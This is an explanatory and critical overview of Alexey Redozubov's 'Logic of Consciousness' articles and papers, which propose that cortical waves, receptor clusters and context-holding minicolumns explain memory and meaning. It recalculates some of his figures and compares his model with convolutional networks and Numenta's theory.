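# Alexey Redozubov's "Logic of Consciousness": the Habr articles and video lectures

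## What is "Logic of Consciousness", and how is it organised?

"Logic of Consciousness" (in Russian, "Логика сознания") is a series of articles about how the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, processes information. Alexey Redozubov, a researcher and software developer, began publishing it on the technology site Habr in 2016, and a course of video lectures accompanies it. Redozubov proposes that small columns of cortical neurons each interpret the same incoming information differently, and that the interpretation that best fits memory is the meaning of that information. He offers this both as an account of the brain and as a starting point for building a machine that thinks as broadly as a person does.

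Habr is a collaborative blog where Russian-speaking programmers and engineers publish articles. It was founded in 2006 and was called Habrahabr until 2018. Readers vote on the articles and argue with their authors in the comments. Habr has no equivalent of a scientific journal's peer review, so the series appeared there without being refereed.

Redozubov's short biography on Underline, which hosts conference talks, describes him as "Mathematic Neurophysiologist AI researcher and developer" and lists his affiliation as Truebraincomputing. In *Brain, meaning and the end of the world*, a post written some time after the series, he introduces himself to Russian readers by saying that he is creating strong artificial intelligence, his usual term for what English speakers call artificial general intelligence. He calls the whole theory the contextual-semantic model.

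### The problem

Redozubov (2014) stated the problem most plainly two years before the series, in *Pattern-wave model of brain function. Mechanisms of information processing*. He begins by remarking that the brain handles information, and that this is perhaps all anyone can say about it with confidence. Engineers know what form information takes in a computer, how the computer stores it and what rules it follows to transform it. Redozubov holds that both the form and the operations are open questions for the brain, and that its architecture differs too much from a computer's for the computer to serve as a guide.

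Redozubov considers two existing answers and rejects both. The first is that each neuron learns to respond to some feature of the input (in the extreme case to a single thing, as with the "grandmother neuron"), and the set of active neurons describes what a person perceives. He objects that one area of the cortex would then have to send its whole picture of activity to the next, and that the bundles of fibres between areas have neither the volume nor the wiring for this. He cites a 1947 paper by Pitts and McCulloch for that point, which is rather old support for a claim so important to his argument. The second answer is that the information lies in the timing of the impulses that neurons emit. He objects that such models have not proved robust against noise, and that they describe information in continuous quantities, whereas he thinks a theory of thought needs discrete ones.

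Redozubov thinks neither approach has produced a convincing associative memory, one that recovers a whole memory from part of it. The usual learning rules adjust the strength of existing connections, so new learning tends to damage old learning. These are reasons to think something is missing, but they don't particularly support Redozubov's own proposal, which needs separate evidence.

The later articles address a further difficulty, ambiguity. Morzhakov and Redozubov (2017), in *An Artificial Neural Network Architecture Based on Context Transformations in Cortical Minicolumns*, point out that almost any sensory data can have different senses in different contexts. A word's sense depends on the conversation, and an object casts a different image on the retina each time a person looks at it. They complain that the artificial networks of the day handled only a few such changes well. A convolutional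 network, the standard tool for images at the time, could recognise a shape anywhere in a picture, but engineers still had to show it the shape in different rotations. Since the cortex looks much the same over its whole surface, Morzhakov and Redozubov expect a single principle to cover changes in position, rotation, tempo, the sense of words and other such changes.

### Neurons, minicolumns and cellular automata

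A neuron, or nerve cell, receives signals mostly through a tree of fine branches called dendrites. It sends its own signal down a single long fibre, the axon, which also branches. The point where the axon of one neuron meets another neuron is a synapse. When a signal arrives there, the axon releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which opens channels in the receiving cell's membrane. A resting neuron keeps a voltage difference of about 70 millivolts across its membrane. Excitatory synapses reduce that difference and inhibitory ones increase it. If the total reduction passes a threshold, the neuron fires a brief impulse called a spike, then cannot fire again for a short time.

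In his 2014 preprint, Redozubov uses the anatomists Braitenberg and Schüz's measurements of rodent brains. One neuron has about 4 millimetres of dendrite with a synapse every half a micrometre, or about 8,000 synapses. Most of them connect it to cells within 100 to 150 micrometres along the cortex.

Anatomists divide the cortex into zones that each handle one kind of information. The primary visual cortex, for example, receives signals from the eyes. Within a zone, the neurons form minicolumns, narrow vertical groups that run through all the layers of the cortex. *Artificial Intelligence Software Structured to Simulate Human Working Memory, Mental Imagery* (2022) gives the usual figures: 80 to 120 neurons in a minicolumn, a width of 30 to 40 micrometres, and around 20 million minicolumns in a human cortex. The hypothesis that minicolumns are the repeated working units of the cortex is much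 older than Redozubov's theory. *The Generalist Brain Module* (Kvalsund and Lepperød, 2025) dates it to the 1970s. Researchers are still investigating what a minicolumn does, and Redozubov proposes an answer based on contexts.

The remaining term, "cellular automaton", comes from mathematics. It refers to a grid of identical cells that change state simultaneously, each following a fixed rule that depends only on its own state and the states of its neighbours. In the best-known example, John Conway's Game of Life, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. This rule produces shapes that travel across the grid indefinitely, although each cell is connected only to its immediate neighbours. The idea seems attractive for a theory of the cortex because neurons also connect mainly to their neighbours, yet information has to get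 from one end of a zone to the other.

### The order of the articles

The series has an introduction and about a dozen further articles. They build on one another, and Redozubov starts a long way from consciousness.

The first article after the introduction describes waves in a cellular automaton. Activity in one small patch of the grid starts a wave, and the pattern the wave makes as it passes any other patch identifies the signal that started it. In the article on dendritic waves, Redozubov then looks for such an automaton in living tissue. He suggests that the medium is the dendrites, which affect one another through spillover, the escape of neurotransmitter from a synapse into the space around it.

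The next two articles concern memory. If a wave carries the same information everywhere it goes, every place it reaches can record that information. Redozubov calls this holographic memory, because each fragment of a hologram contains the whole picture. In his model, every minicolumn in a zone holds a complete copy of that zone's memory. The model involves no optical or quantum process. The article on "the secret of brain memory" discusses what in a neuron could physically hold such a record. The 2014 preprint had already proposed clusters of receptors on the surface of the dendrite, outside the synapses.

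The article on a semantic approach to information then turns to what it is for information to have a meaning. It introduces the context, a set of rules for turning incoming information into an interpretation. The following article, on the cortex as a space for computing meanings, returns to anatomy and assigns each minicolumn its own context. This gives the complete copies of memory a use, because each minicolumn can check its interpretation against everything the zone remembers.

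Redozubov devotes an article to the self-organisation of contexts, which covers where they come from and why they sit where they do. In the model, neighbouring minicolumns hold similar contexts. In *Discrete approach to machine learning*, Kashitsyn and Shabanov (2025), who base their research mainly on his, report that he saw this ordering as a way for the brain to reduce the supply and wiring it needs. The article on spatial maps compares the idea with the maps that physiologists find in real cortex. In the visual cortex, for instance, the preferred angle of a line changes smoothly from one minicolumn to the next, in pinwheel-like rings. Kashitsyn and Shabanov credit Redozubov with showing how a single zone could hold contexts for orientation, horizontal and vertical shift, and which eye dominates.

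The comparison of artificial neural networks with real minicolumns comes next. In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that the cells in one column of the visual cortex respond to lines at the same angle. Engineers drew on this finding for networks made of feature detectors, including the convolutional network. Morzhakov and Redozubov interpret it differently. They propose that a minicolumn that prefers a certain angle presents the zone's input as it would look after a rotation, and that each minicolumn then searches its version of the input for the same set of patterns.

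The last articles are closer to engineering. One is about generalisation, the problem of finding what different experiences have in common. Another is about coding sight and sound. Kashitsyn and Shabanov, who took over this part of the programme, describe it exactly. A code is a long string of zeros and ones in which only a few positions hold a one. No single position means anything, and similar things receive codes that overlap. With 128 positions and 12 ones, there are about 2.37 × 10<sup>16</sup> possible codes. The article on combinatorial space is about looking for regularities in such codes by using many small selections of their positions.

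The two halves of the series depend on each other less than this order suggests. When Morzhakov and Redozubov built a working program around contexts, they used ordinary artificial neural networks, without waves or dendrites. A reader could reject the biology of the early articles and still take the later ones seriously as a proposal about computation. Likewise, waves that identify their source would be an interesting discovery even if minicolumns had nothing to do with contexts.

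### Articles and lectures

Despite the series' title, none of these articles is about consciousness. Redozubov covers that topic in the lectures. A 2020 conference paper by Redozubov cites a video called "Part 14. Consciousness". The written series ends before Part 14, so the lectures seem to continue where the articles stop.

Otherwise, the articles and videos overlap. Redozubov describes his work on the model as a series of articles on Habr and many videos on YouTube, and does not present either as the definitive version. *Brain, meaning and the end of the world* reads as an article, but in its closing lines Redozubov calls it a video, made as a provocation. An article is easier to quote and check than a lecture, so where both exist, the written text is the safer guide to his claims.

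### Where the series falls in Redozubov's work

Before "Logic of Consciousness", Redozubov wrote a series called "Logic of Thinking". The 2014 preprint is the first formal statement of the wave model. A library record lists it under the longer title *Pattern-wave model of brain. Mechanisms of information processing, memory organization* and dates it to July 2014. Its abstract covers waves, the detection of patterns on dendrites and the transfer of information between regions of the cortex, but not contexts or meaning.

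In 2017, Redozubov published a chapter called "Holographic Memory" in a Springer book series on neural systems. The chapter combines the ideas that each minicolumn holds a full copy of memory and that each interprets the input separately. It covers much of the same material as the first half of the Habr series, in a more academic form. The paper with Morzhakov followed in December 2017 and cites the chapter for the origins of its approach.

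The later work belongs to a group called True Brain Computing. A member of the forum of Numenta, an American company with its own theory of the cortex, probably described this group in an undated thread, *Interesting A(G)I attempt*. The poster names no one, but mentions a Russian group that builds AI on assumptions about minicolumns, and regrets that most of its material is in Russian. The 2020 conference paper, on the meaning of things as a concept in the architecture of strong AI, has one co-author. In 2021 Redozubov followed it with a set of papers, in at least three parts, on formalising meaning. *Brain, meaning and the end of the world* is undated, but it mentions GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, so it must be from that year or later.

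The Habr articles remain useful alongside the papers because some of Redozubov's ideas are described mainly in popular accounts. Kashitsyn and Shabanov note that many of his concepts "have not been properly formalised in scientific articles", which makes the sources of those concepts hard to trace, and they refer the reader to a series of popular articles for a description.

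## How does the series say the cortex carries and stores information?

The 2014 preprint starts with the dendrite and works up to the wave, the reverse of the Habr series. The numbers below come from the preprint, where it is easier to see what the mechanism would need in order to work.

### From spillover to a wave

If ten neighbouring neurons fire at about the same moment, their axons release neurotransmitter at thousands of synapses, and a little of it leaks into the fluid between the cells. The axons of several of the ten happen to come close together at a few spots along a nearby neuron's dendrite, and their neurotransmitter collects there. Redozubov calls these spots synaptic traps. Because the wiring is irregular, a different ten neurons would fill different traps.

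The dendrite also needs to detect a full trap, and Redozubov proposes that metabotropic receptors outside the synapses do this. When neurotransmitter binds to one of these, the receptor activates a protein inside the cell and starts a chain of chemical messengers, which can open channels elsewhere. Many receptors inside synapses are instead ionotropic, meaning they are themselves channels and change the cell's voltage directly. According to the textbook he cites, the chain started by a metabotropic receptor can amplify a signal tens or hundreds of thousands of times. Cells that detect light and smell work this way. A trace of neurotransmitter outside a synapse could therefore, in principle, make a neuron fire.

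Redozubov proposes that full traps cause what physiologists call spontaneous spikes, the single spikes that neurons occasionally fire with no obvious cause. Strong input through the synapses usually makes a neuron fire a series of spikes instead. He cites a 1971 Soviet study of the sensorimotor cortex in which spontaneous spikes appeared even when the membrane's voltage was further than usual from the firing threshold.

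The neurons that respond form another small active group. Their neurotransmitter fills traps slightly further out, so more neurons fire and a wave spreads. The wiring determines which neurons respond at each step, so the same starting group should always produce the same sequence. A neuron far away could then identify the original signal from the wave pattern around it, without a direct connection to the source.

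Spillover itself is well established. Redozubov cites work by Rusakov and Kullmann on how glutamate, the main excitatory neurotransmitter, diffuses outside synapses in the hippocampus. Physiologists have also filmed waves in the cortex, using dyes that change colour with voltage. Redozubov reproduces one recording from a 5-millimetre stretch of rat cortex, in which a full cycle takes 84 milliseconds. Other recordings show waves that reflect at the border of a zone or form spirals. But these dyes show the average voltage of many cells, so they can't show whether the particular neurons firing in a wave identify its source, which Redozubov's theory requires.

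Speed is also a problem. If a wave crosses those 5 millimetres within one cycle, in steps of about 150 micrometres (roughly the distance over which neighbouring neurons connect), each step can take only about 2.5 milliseconds. Metabotropic receptors usually need tens of milliseconds or longer to affect a cell's voltage. Ordinary synapses are fast enough, so they more likely carry the waves in the films.

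### How selective is a synaptic trap?

For the model to work, some neurons, but not too many, must have a suitable trap for each signal. In Redozubov's example, the axons of 650 neighbouring neurons can reach a given dendrite. The dendrite has 25,000 sources of neurotransmitter along it, about three times the number of its own synapses, presumably because synapses on neighbouring dendrites leak too. A trap is a spot within reach of 15 sources. A signal is ten active neurons, or about 1.5% of the 650.

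Such a signal activates an average of only 0.23 sources per trap, because each of a trap's 15 sources has a 10 in 650 chance of belonging to an active neuron. However, each neuron has thousands of places where a better match could occur. Redozubov calculates that 99.6% of neurons have a trap reached by three of the ten active neurons, 28.7% have one reached by four, and only 1.6% have one reached by five. The last figure is about right, since sliding a window of 15 along a row of 25,000 randomly active sources gives a little under 2%.

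If a neuron fires only when one of its traps receives neurotransmitter from five active neurons, about 1.6% of the 650 neurons, or roughly ten, will respond. These ten can start the next step of the wave, and another signal would usually activate a different ten.

A trap is only useful if other signals rarely fill it. Redozubov imagines a dictionary of 10,000 random signals and asks how likely it is that any of the other 9,999 would also send K or more hits to a trap. An active neuron in one of those signals has a 15 in 650 chance of being among the trap's sources, and there are ten active neurons. The chance of exactly K hits from one other signal is therefore

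p(K) = C(10, K) × (15/650)<sup>K</sup> × (635/650)<sup>10−K</sup>,

where C(10, K) is the number of ways to choose K of the ten neurons.

The preprint prints this formula with 15 trials instead of ten. This must be a slip, because the sum on the next line stops at ten. At five hits it would overstate false matches about tenfold. But Redozubov's table of results contains a larger error in the opposite direction. Its values match a calculation with ten trials and a chance of 15 in 10,000 for each, so the size of the dictionary seems to have replaced the number of neurons. Using 650 gives very different results:

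| Active neurons reaching the trap | Neurons with such a trap (preprint) | Chance of a false match (preprint) | Chance of a false match (recalculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.6% | 1 in 250 | almost certain |
| 4 | 28.7% | 1 in 95,000 | about 2 in 5 |
| 5 | 1.6% | 1 in 53 million | about 1 in 67 |
| 6 | 0.1% | 1 in 43 billion | about 1 in 3,400 |

Redozubov concludes that three hits give some selectivity and that five give reliable recognition. With the corrected figures, three hits are useless for a dictionary of this size. Five still work fairly well, so his main point holds, but by a much smaller margin. Recognition would probably be worse with real signals, because the calculation assumes random signals, and the overlapping codes in the later Habr articles are more likely to fill the same traps.

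The 1.6% also depends heavily on the starting assumptions, which Redozubov varies one at a time. The share of neurons that have a trap with five hits rises to 3.3% with 50,000 sources, 5.1% with traps of 20 sources, 9.8% with 15 active neurons in the signal instead of ten, and 14.5% with 400 neighbouring neurons instead of 650.

The last of these is a serious problem for the wave, because 50% more active neurons produce six times as many responses. A wave that is slightly too strong will therefore grow faster with each step, while one that is slightly too weak will die out. Redozubov recognises that the share of neurons that respond must suit the share that are active, and suggests that the wave settles at a level set by the cortex, but his own table is evidence against this. Something else, perhaps inhibition, would have to keep the wave steady.

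### Waves on a grid

The cellular automaton avoids these complications. In the preprint's version, Redozubov places neurons on a flat grid, where each can detect the activity of every neuron within a certain radius. He then activates a small patch. If a resting neuron has enough active neighbours, it fires with a small fixed probability. Whether or not it fires, it stores the set of active neighbours and its own response to them. When the same set appears again, it can repeat that response, so a wave that first spread through random firing becomes reproducible.

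Each cell in Redozubov's grid builds up its own list of the patterns it responds to, unlike a cell in the Game of Life. The wave pattern changes from place to place, but a trained grid produces the same changes each time, so the pattern still identifies its source.

Redozubov reports that the simulation gives stable results over "a wide range of parameters", and that several different learning rules work. His evidence is mostly pictures of the grid at successive moments. After training on two sources separately, he starts both waves together, and they pass through each other with their patterns unchanged. As he adds more signals, neurons eventually respond to accidental mixtures of several waves. These false responses trigger others until the whole grid is active, which he compares to an epileptic seizure.

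The simulations show that waves can carry an identity across a grid if neurons have this kind of memory, but they are much weaker evidence that neurons do have it. The program gives each neuron its list of patterns directly, without modeling dendrites or diffusing neurotransmitter. It also uses a fixed firing probability that keeps the wave at a suitable strength, so it doesn't test the instability in the trap arithmetic.

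Redozubov also uses the simulation to explain how narrow fibre bundles could carry information between zones. He copies the activity of a small area of one grid to a small area of a second grid. When a wave reaches the first area, the copied activity starts a wave in the second grid, with a pattern that depends on the original signal. He calls this connection a wavefront tunnel. He estimates that about a thousand fibres, from an area around 200 micrometres across, would be enough. Some fibres could cross or be missing, since the pattern in the receiving zone only has to be consistent, not a faithful copy. This is an attractive answer to a real problem, but it depends on the waves existing.

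The same mechanism could store a link between two signals. When waves A and B reach the same patch together, some neurons there fire as part of B's pattern while neurotransmitter from A's pattern fills some of their traps. If these neurons make those traps sensitive, A can later make them fire without B. They then reproduce a fragment of B's pattern, and since any compact pattern can start a wave, the patch sends out B again.

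Similarly, an optical hologram that has recorded two beams together can reconstruct one when the other shines on it. In the cortex, though, it is not clear that the new wave would match the old B everywhere. Neurons on the side B first came from learned its pattern when it was travelling in the opposite direction, so they would need some further training to recognise it on its way back.

### A full copy in every minicolumn

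In the preprint, Redozubov suggests that a neuron can "see" what is happening throughout the brain from the waves around it. The 2017 chapter makes the stronger claim that each minicolumn holds its zone's whole memory. A minicolumn that receives all the passing information could store a full copy, but it could also keep only a small part.

Full copies also limit storage. In the preprint, each neuron has hundreds of thousands of receptor clusters, so a minicolumn of a hundred neurons would have tens of millions. If every minicolumn holds the same memories, a zone of a million minicolumns can store no more than a single minicolumn can.

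A minicolumn also seems too small to identify a signal alone. At 1.5% activity, only one or two of its hundred neurons would fire as a wave passes. There are 4,950 ways to choose two neurons from a hundred, fewer than the 10,000 signals in the preprint's dictionary. The minicolumn's neurons would therefore also have to read the pattern in the surrounding half-dozen minicolumns. The model allows this, since the 650 neighbours cover about that area, but a minicolumn's complete copy would then be of little use unless the surrounding minicolumns also worked.

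Redozubov borrows the word "holographic" from a tradition that includes the neuroscientist Karl Pribram, whom he cites. Pribram compared memory to the interference patterns in a hologram. *General Scope Of The Holonomic Brain Theory*, an outline of Pribram's theory, describes brain processes as distributed as much as localised. Redozubov agrees that memory is spread out, but he proposes a different mechanism. Optical holography records how waves interfere, so it needs coherent waves, whose peaks and troughs keep a fixed relation. Redozubov's waves are sets of discrete spikes, and a neuron only has to recognise which of its neighbours are active.

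The two ideas also differ in what a fragment contains. Smith (2003) explains in *Pribram's Holonomic Theory of Memory* that half a hologram shows the whole image at half clarity. In Redozubov's model, a single minicolumn holds the whole memory at full clarity. Damage to part of a zone should therefore leave every stored item intact, although the zone would lose some of its ways of interpreting new information. If memory worked like an ordinary hologram, the same damage would make the items less clear.

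Jeff Hawkins, a co-founder of Numenta, makes a claim closer to Redozubov's in a separate theory. In *Have We Missed Half of What the Neocortex Does?* (2017), he proposes that cortical columns learn complete models of objects. As the sensors move, a column combines what it senses with the location of each feature on the object. It builds its model from its own experience and doesn't need a wave to deliver everything known elsewhere in the zone. Evidence that columns store whole objects would therefore make Redozubov's claim less strange, but it wouldn't show that all the columns in a zone share one memory.

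### Receptor clusters or synapses?

Redozubov takes his physical storage mechanism largely from A. N. Radchenko, a researcher in St Petersburg. In *Информационные механизмы нейрона и нейронной памяти* ("Information mechanisms of the neuron and neuronal memory"), Radchenko (2002) attributed memory to changes in the shape of the membrane of the cell body and dendrites, and linked those changes to spontaneous firing. In *Информационный ключ к памяти мозга* ("The information key to the brain's memory"), Radchenko (2006) described receptors that interact with one another and form mosaics of clusters on the membrane.

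According to the preprint, receptors outside the synapses drift into traps, join in pairs and then form larger clusters. Each receptor has electrically charged ends on either side of the membrane. A change in voltage or contact with neurotransmitter can push these ends outwards, where they react more readily, or draw them in, where they react less. Redozubov suggests that a cluster can lock into a sensitive or an insensitive state for a long time. When the trap fills, a sensitive cluster makes the neuron fire, while an insensitive one blocks that response.

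Redozubov says that one set of synaptic strengths gives a neuron one typical stimulus, whereas receptor clusters could let it learn thousands of separate combinations and change one without disturbing the others. The neuron could also recognise a stored signal among several simultaneous ones, because a trap responds to its own few sources whatever the other neurons do. Redozubov compares this to a Bloom filter, a compact record that a program uses to check whether an item belongs to a set. A Bloom filter never misses an item in the set but, like a trap, sometimes accepts one that isn't there.

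Redozubov acknowledges that the receptor mechanisms are hard to describe reliably, and he lists assumptions about them, including "a very flexible mechanism" for switching clusters and another for making the changes last. The evidence he cites for moving receptors doesn't establish these mechanisms. One of the papers is about NMDA receptors, which are ionotropic, whereas his storage depends on metabotropic behaviour. A receptor's ability to move is also weak evidence that a cluster can keep one state for years.

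The two kinds of memory could also interfere with each other. When a synapse changes strength, it may release a different amount of neurotransmitter, which would alter the traps around it. Redozubov recognizes this and suggests that glial cells, the brain's supporting cells, might compensate. He proposes another remedy for growth and the loss of old neurons, in which the brain could fix a wave pattern by making the right traps sensitive and silencing those that almost match. Both remedies are possible, but each adds a mechanism that nobody has shown to exist.

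Most neuroscientists place long-term memory in the connections between neurons. According to Wolfram Science's *[Human] memory*, researchers have suspected since the early 1900s that synaptic strengths encode it, and in some cases these strengths change immediately when neurons are active together, with the changes lasting for hours or more. In 2014, Roberto Malinow's laboratory found causal evidence in rats trained to fear the stimulation of certain nerve fibres. Weakening the synapses of those fibres removed the fear response, and strengthening them restored it. Nobody has done a comparable experiment with Redozubov's receptor clusters.

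The critics of purely synaptic memory still have a point. Arshavsky (2021), in *Память* ("Memory"), argues that knowledge of higher brain functions, including memory, rests largely on prior assumptions rather than established facts. Some experiments suggest that memory depends on more than synaptic strength. In 2015, Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory gave mice a drug that blocked the usual strengthening of synapses after fear training. The mice did not show the memory when they returned to the place where they had been trained, but the researchers could bring it out by using light to activate the neurons involved in learning. This result is harder to reconcile with the idea that memory consists only of strengthened synapses than with the laboratory's preferred interpretation, that memory lies in which neurons connect to which.

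Germund Hesslow's group in Lund found something closer to Redozubov's proposal. The group trained single cells in the cerebellum of ferrets to pause after a particular delay, although the input contained no such timing. The researchers concluded that the cell itself stored the delay, and later found that blocking one type of metabotropic receptor disrupted the learned pause. So a neuron may well store something other than through the strength of its synapses, and metabotropic receptors may be involved. But this is limited support for Redozubov's proposal, because the experiments involved a single learned delay in the cerebellum and he proposes thousands of patterns on a cortical dendrite.

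Redozubov can fairly say that the standard view leaves a gap. *A columnar model explaining long-term memory*, which proposes a different mechanism, criticizes most research for concentrating on local connections between neurons, and counts the holographic model among the few that tie neurons directly to the contents of memory. Redozubov's proposal is specific, which makes it easier to test. The most direct test would be to fill a single trap without exciting the neuron's synapses, and see whether the neuron fires and whether it can learn to stop.

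## How does it explain meaning and consciousness?

In their conference paper *The Meaning of Things as a Concept in a Strong AI Architecture*, Redozubov and Dmitry Klepikov describe how a zone of the cortex could find the meaning of information. The paper appears in Goertzel, Panov and colleagues' *Artificial General Intelligence* (2020).

Redozubov and Klepikov start with the old philosophical question of what makes a thing what it is. They object to the common answer, a list of its features, because nobody can know in advance which features will matter. Only a small tail distinguishes Q from O, so a program that drops minor features to save space will sometimes drop the one it needs. If the program keeps them all, the number of possible combinations grows too fast to handle. In *Formalization of the meaning. Part 1* (2021), Redozubov says that many attempts at strong AI have relied on defining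 concepts by their features, and he presents a formal model of meaning as an alternative.

### Many interpretations at once

When information I reaches a zone, every minicolumn receives it. Minicolumn N rewrites it by the rules of its own context, C<sub>N</sub>, to produce an interpretation, I′<sub>N</sub> = C<sub>N</sub>(I). Each minicolumn then compares its interpretation with its copy of the zone's memory. If an interpretation closely matches the memory, its context is probably the right one, and that interpretation is the meaning. Redozubov and Klepikov suggest that there could be a million contexts.

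A shift cipher, in which the sender moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, is a convenient illustration. Imagine a zone with 26 minicolumns, one for each shift, which all remember the same English words. Five of them would produce these results:

| Rule of the minicolumn | KHOOR becomes | SLEEP becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the letters alone | KHOOR | SLEEP |
| Move them back 1 | JGNNQ | RKDDO |
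| Move them back 2 | IFMMP | QJCCN |
| Move them back 3 | HELLO | PIBBM |
| Move them back 17 | TQXXA | BUNNY |

When KHOOR arrives, only the minicolumn that moves letters back three places produces a word. This identifies both the word, HELLO, and the shift, which helps in reading the rest of the message. The zone can do this without having received KHOOR before, whereas a system that stored every enciphered form separately would have to learn HELLO 26 times. For Redozubov and Klepikov, the main attraction of the approach is that once the brain has remembered something in one context, it can recognise it in the others.

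They make a similar comparison themselves, with Alan Turing's work on the German Enigma cipher. They say each processor that tried a setting had to check for itself whether the expected words had appeared, and each minicolumn needs its own memory for the same reason. This is a good argument for trying many settings in parallel, but a weaker one for giving each minicolumn a copy of the memory. Turing's machines tested settings against a short guessed phrase, and didn't each hold a dictionary. The 26 minicolumns could also take turns consulting a single memory, though the search would be slower.

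Trying more contexts also produces more accidental matches. There are about 11.9 million five-letter strings, so if memory holds 10,000 five-letter words, the 25 wrong shifts will produce a word by chance about once in 50 messages. A million unrelated rules would produce about 840 words for each message.

The codes in the later Habr articles make chance matches much rarer, but they don't eliminate them. Take a code of the size that Kashitsyn and Shabanov describe, with 128 positions and 12 ones, and suppose that a zone has a million contexts and a million memories, all random. An exact match would almost never happen by chance, but about 150,000 comparisons would agree on at least eight of the 12 ones, and about 19 would agree on at least ten. A "close" match would therefore have to be almost perfect to distinguish the right interpretation from chance matches. Longer codes would help, so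 this problem doesn't rule out the model.

### When two interpretations fit

SLEEP is a word as it stands, but it is also BUNNY with each letter moved back nine places in the alphabet. The minicolumn that leaves letters unchanged finds SLEEP, while the one that moves them forward nine places finds BUNNY. Both matches are perfect, so memory alone can't choose between them.

Redozubov and Klepikov accept that the same information can have several meanings and propose a weighted random choice when the brain needs only one. If the weights depend only on how well each interpretation matches, this amounts to tossing a coin. It would make more sense for the weights to include how often each context has been right before. Most English text isn't enciphered, so the choice should usually be SLEEP.

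The rest of the message would be a better guide. If the next word is YFGJ, the minicolumn that shifts letters 17 places produces BUNNY HOPS, and the one that leaves letters alone produces SLEEP YFGJ. To use this, the zone would have to carry a context over from one word to the next or get a hint from elsewhere. Morzhakov and Redozubov suggest that hints could come from other zones, since the patterns one zone detects may be contexts for others.

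The Necker cube is a similar case in human vision. People can see this line drawing as a cube from above or from below, but only one way at a time, and the view switches every few seconds. A random choice between two good matches could explain the switching, but something would also have to hold each choice steady until the next switch.

### Is a match with memory a meaning?

The procedure explains recognition better than meaning. The cipher-reading zone can find HELLO without containing anything about what people use the word for. Redozubov could reply that real memories contain much more than words. Redozubov and Klepikov propose that the brain stores descriptions of events rather than images, and that the hippocampus, a structure important for forming new memories, gives each description a key recording the time, place and other circumstances. HELLO would then bring back memories of greetings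 and the people who gave them. This account is more convincing, but it explains meaning mainly through the links between memories, which the definition of meaning leaves out.

The definition also needs a starting point. A newborn's first experiences match nothing in memory, so they would have no meaning. It is hard to see how they could then give meaning to later ones. Hunger, pain or inborn reflexes might provide a start, but they aren't matches with memory.

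Redozubov and Klepikov say that all information in the brain is semantic, even in the primary visual cortex. They seem to mean mainly that the brain uses discrete descriptions rather than continuous signals. That may be true, but it isn't enough to explain meaning, since a barcode is also discrete.

### How a minicolumn could learn its context

The eyes constantly make tiny, fast movements called microsaccades. Before and after each one, the brain receives almost the same picture in slightly different positions. It also receives a signal for the movement from the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain that helps direct the eyes. Redozubov and Klepikov propose that the brain collects many such pairs of pictures and works out, for each movement, the rule that turns one picture into the other. Each rule is then a context, which the brain has learned without prior knowledge of geometry.

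Redozubov extends this to sound and every other kind of information. The brain observes how information changes in the presence of some phenomenon, and learns the change. But eye movements make this learning unusually easy, because each one provides two views of the same scene and a label for the difference. In the cipher example, this would be like receiving a message, the same message in cipher, and the number of places the sender had moved the letters. Someone who hears an ironic remark has no literal version to compare it with and no signal that marks it as irony. The brain would need some other way to learn contexts for the senses of words, and a theory of thought depends heavily on those contexts.

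Even in vision, contexts lead to the same combinatorial explosion that Redozubov and Klepikov hoped to avoid in features. A hundred horizontal positions, a hundred vertical ones, 36 angles and five sizes make 1.8 million combinations, too many for a million contexts to cover. One zone could handle position and another angle, but the first would then have to find a match for an object that was still at the wrong angle.

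Keeping similar contexts in neighbouring minicolumns would help when no context fits exactly. An object turned by 33 degrees would match fairly well in the minicolumns for 30 and 35 degrees, and since these would be neighbours, the zone could treat them as one answer. But the smooth maps in real visual cortex aren't specific evidence for contexts, because feature detectors could be arranged in the same order.

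### What combinatorial space adds

Contexts help a zone recognise the same thing after a familiar change. To generalise, the zone must also find what different things have in common, and Redozubov uses combinatorial space to look for this. Axons and dendrites cross at random, so a minicolumn contains a vast number of places that each receive a different small selection of the signals in a code. Redozubov and Klepikov propose that the minicolumn stores its descriptions at these places. If two experiences have something in common, their codes share some 1s, and a place that receives several of these shared 1s will get the same combination both times.

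Suppose two codes of 128 positions share five ones. There are about 265 million ways to choose five positions out of 128, which is a lot to check. But if a minicolumn has 25,000 places that each receive 15 random positions, about 15 of those places will receive at least four of the five. These places can store the combination the first time and respond to it the second time, without advance information about which positions matter. The same search might even find the rules of a context, if some places received signals from both the original information and the changed version.

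The other places will store coincidences, so the minicolumn has to keep the combinations that recur and drop the rest. This makes regularities easier to find but doesn't ensure that they are useful concepts, since things can often occur together for uninteresting reasons.

### Convolutional networks and Numenta

A convolutional network learns a small filter once and applies it at every position in a picture. Redozubov and Klepikov describe the filter as a kind of memory, and point out that one could transform the picture instead of the memory. For changes of position, these are the same calculation. Comparing the filter with the picture gives the same result whether the filter moves three pixels to the right or the picture moves three pixels to the left.

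Redozubov's model differs from a convolutional network mainly in where the rule comes from. Engineers build the movement of the filter into the network because they already know that objects can appear anywhere in a picture. In Redozubov's model, the brain learns this and could in principle learn other transformations in the same way. Morzhakov and Redozubov therefore set no limit on the type of input or transformation. Covering more kinds of transformation is less distinctive, since engineers can build those in too. In 2016, for example, Taco Cohen and Max Welling described a network that also rotates its filters.

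Convolutional networks usually build an object from small features over many layers and lose some information about position along the way. In Redozubov's model, a minicolumn compares a whole interpretation with memory, and the zone records which context produced the match. Geoffrey Hinton's capsule networks, which Redozubov and Klepikov acknowledge as similar in some ways, also represent an object separately from its position and angle.

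In 2014, Redozubov criticised Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron, an ancestor of the convolutional network, as biologically weak and suitable only for vision. But Redozubov's own theory needs the same memory all over the zone. Unless the waves work as he describes, that seems at least as difficult as having the same detector all over the visual field, which the neocognitron needs.

Numenta's theory also involves a change of description. When a fingertip touches a cup, the column that Hawkins describes needs the feature's location on the cup rather than its position relative to the body. Converting one to the other is a transformation, which Redozubov could reasonably call an interpretation. Both theories separate an object from the way a person happens to encounter it, and on this point they differ largely in wording.

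Hawkins and Redozubov disagree more clearly about how columns divide the work. In Hawkins's theory, columns receive different parts of the input, and each learns its own models through movement. In Redozubov's, the minicolumns in a zone receive the same input, share the same memories and differ only in their rules, so the zone can try all its interpretations from a single glance.

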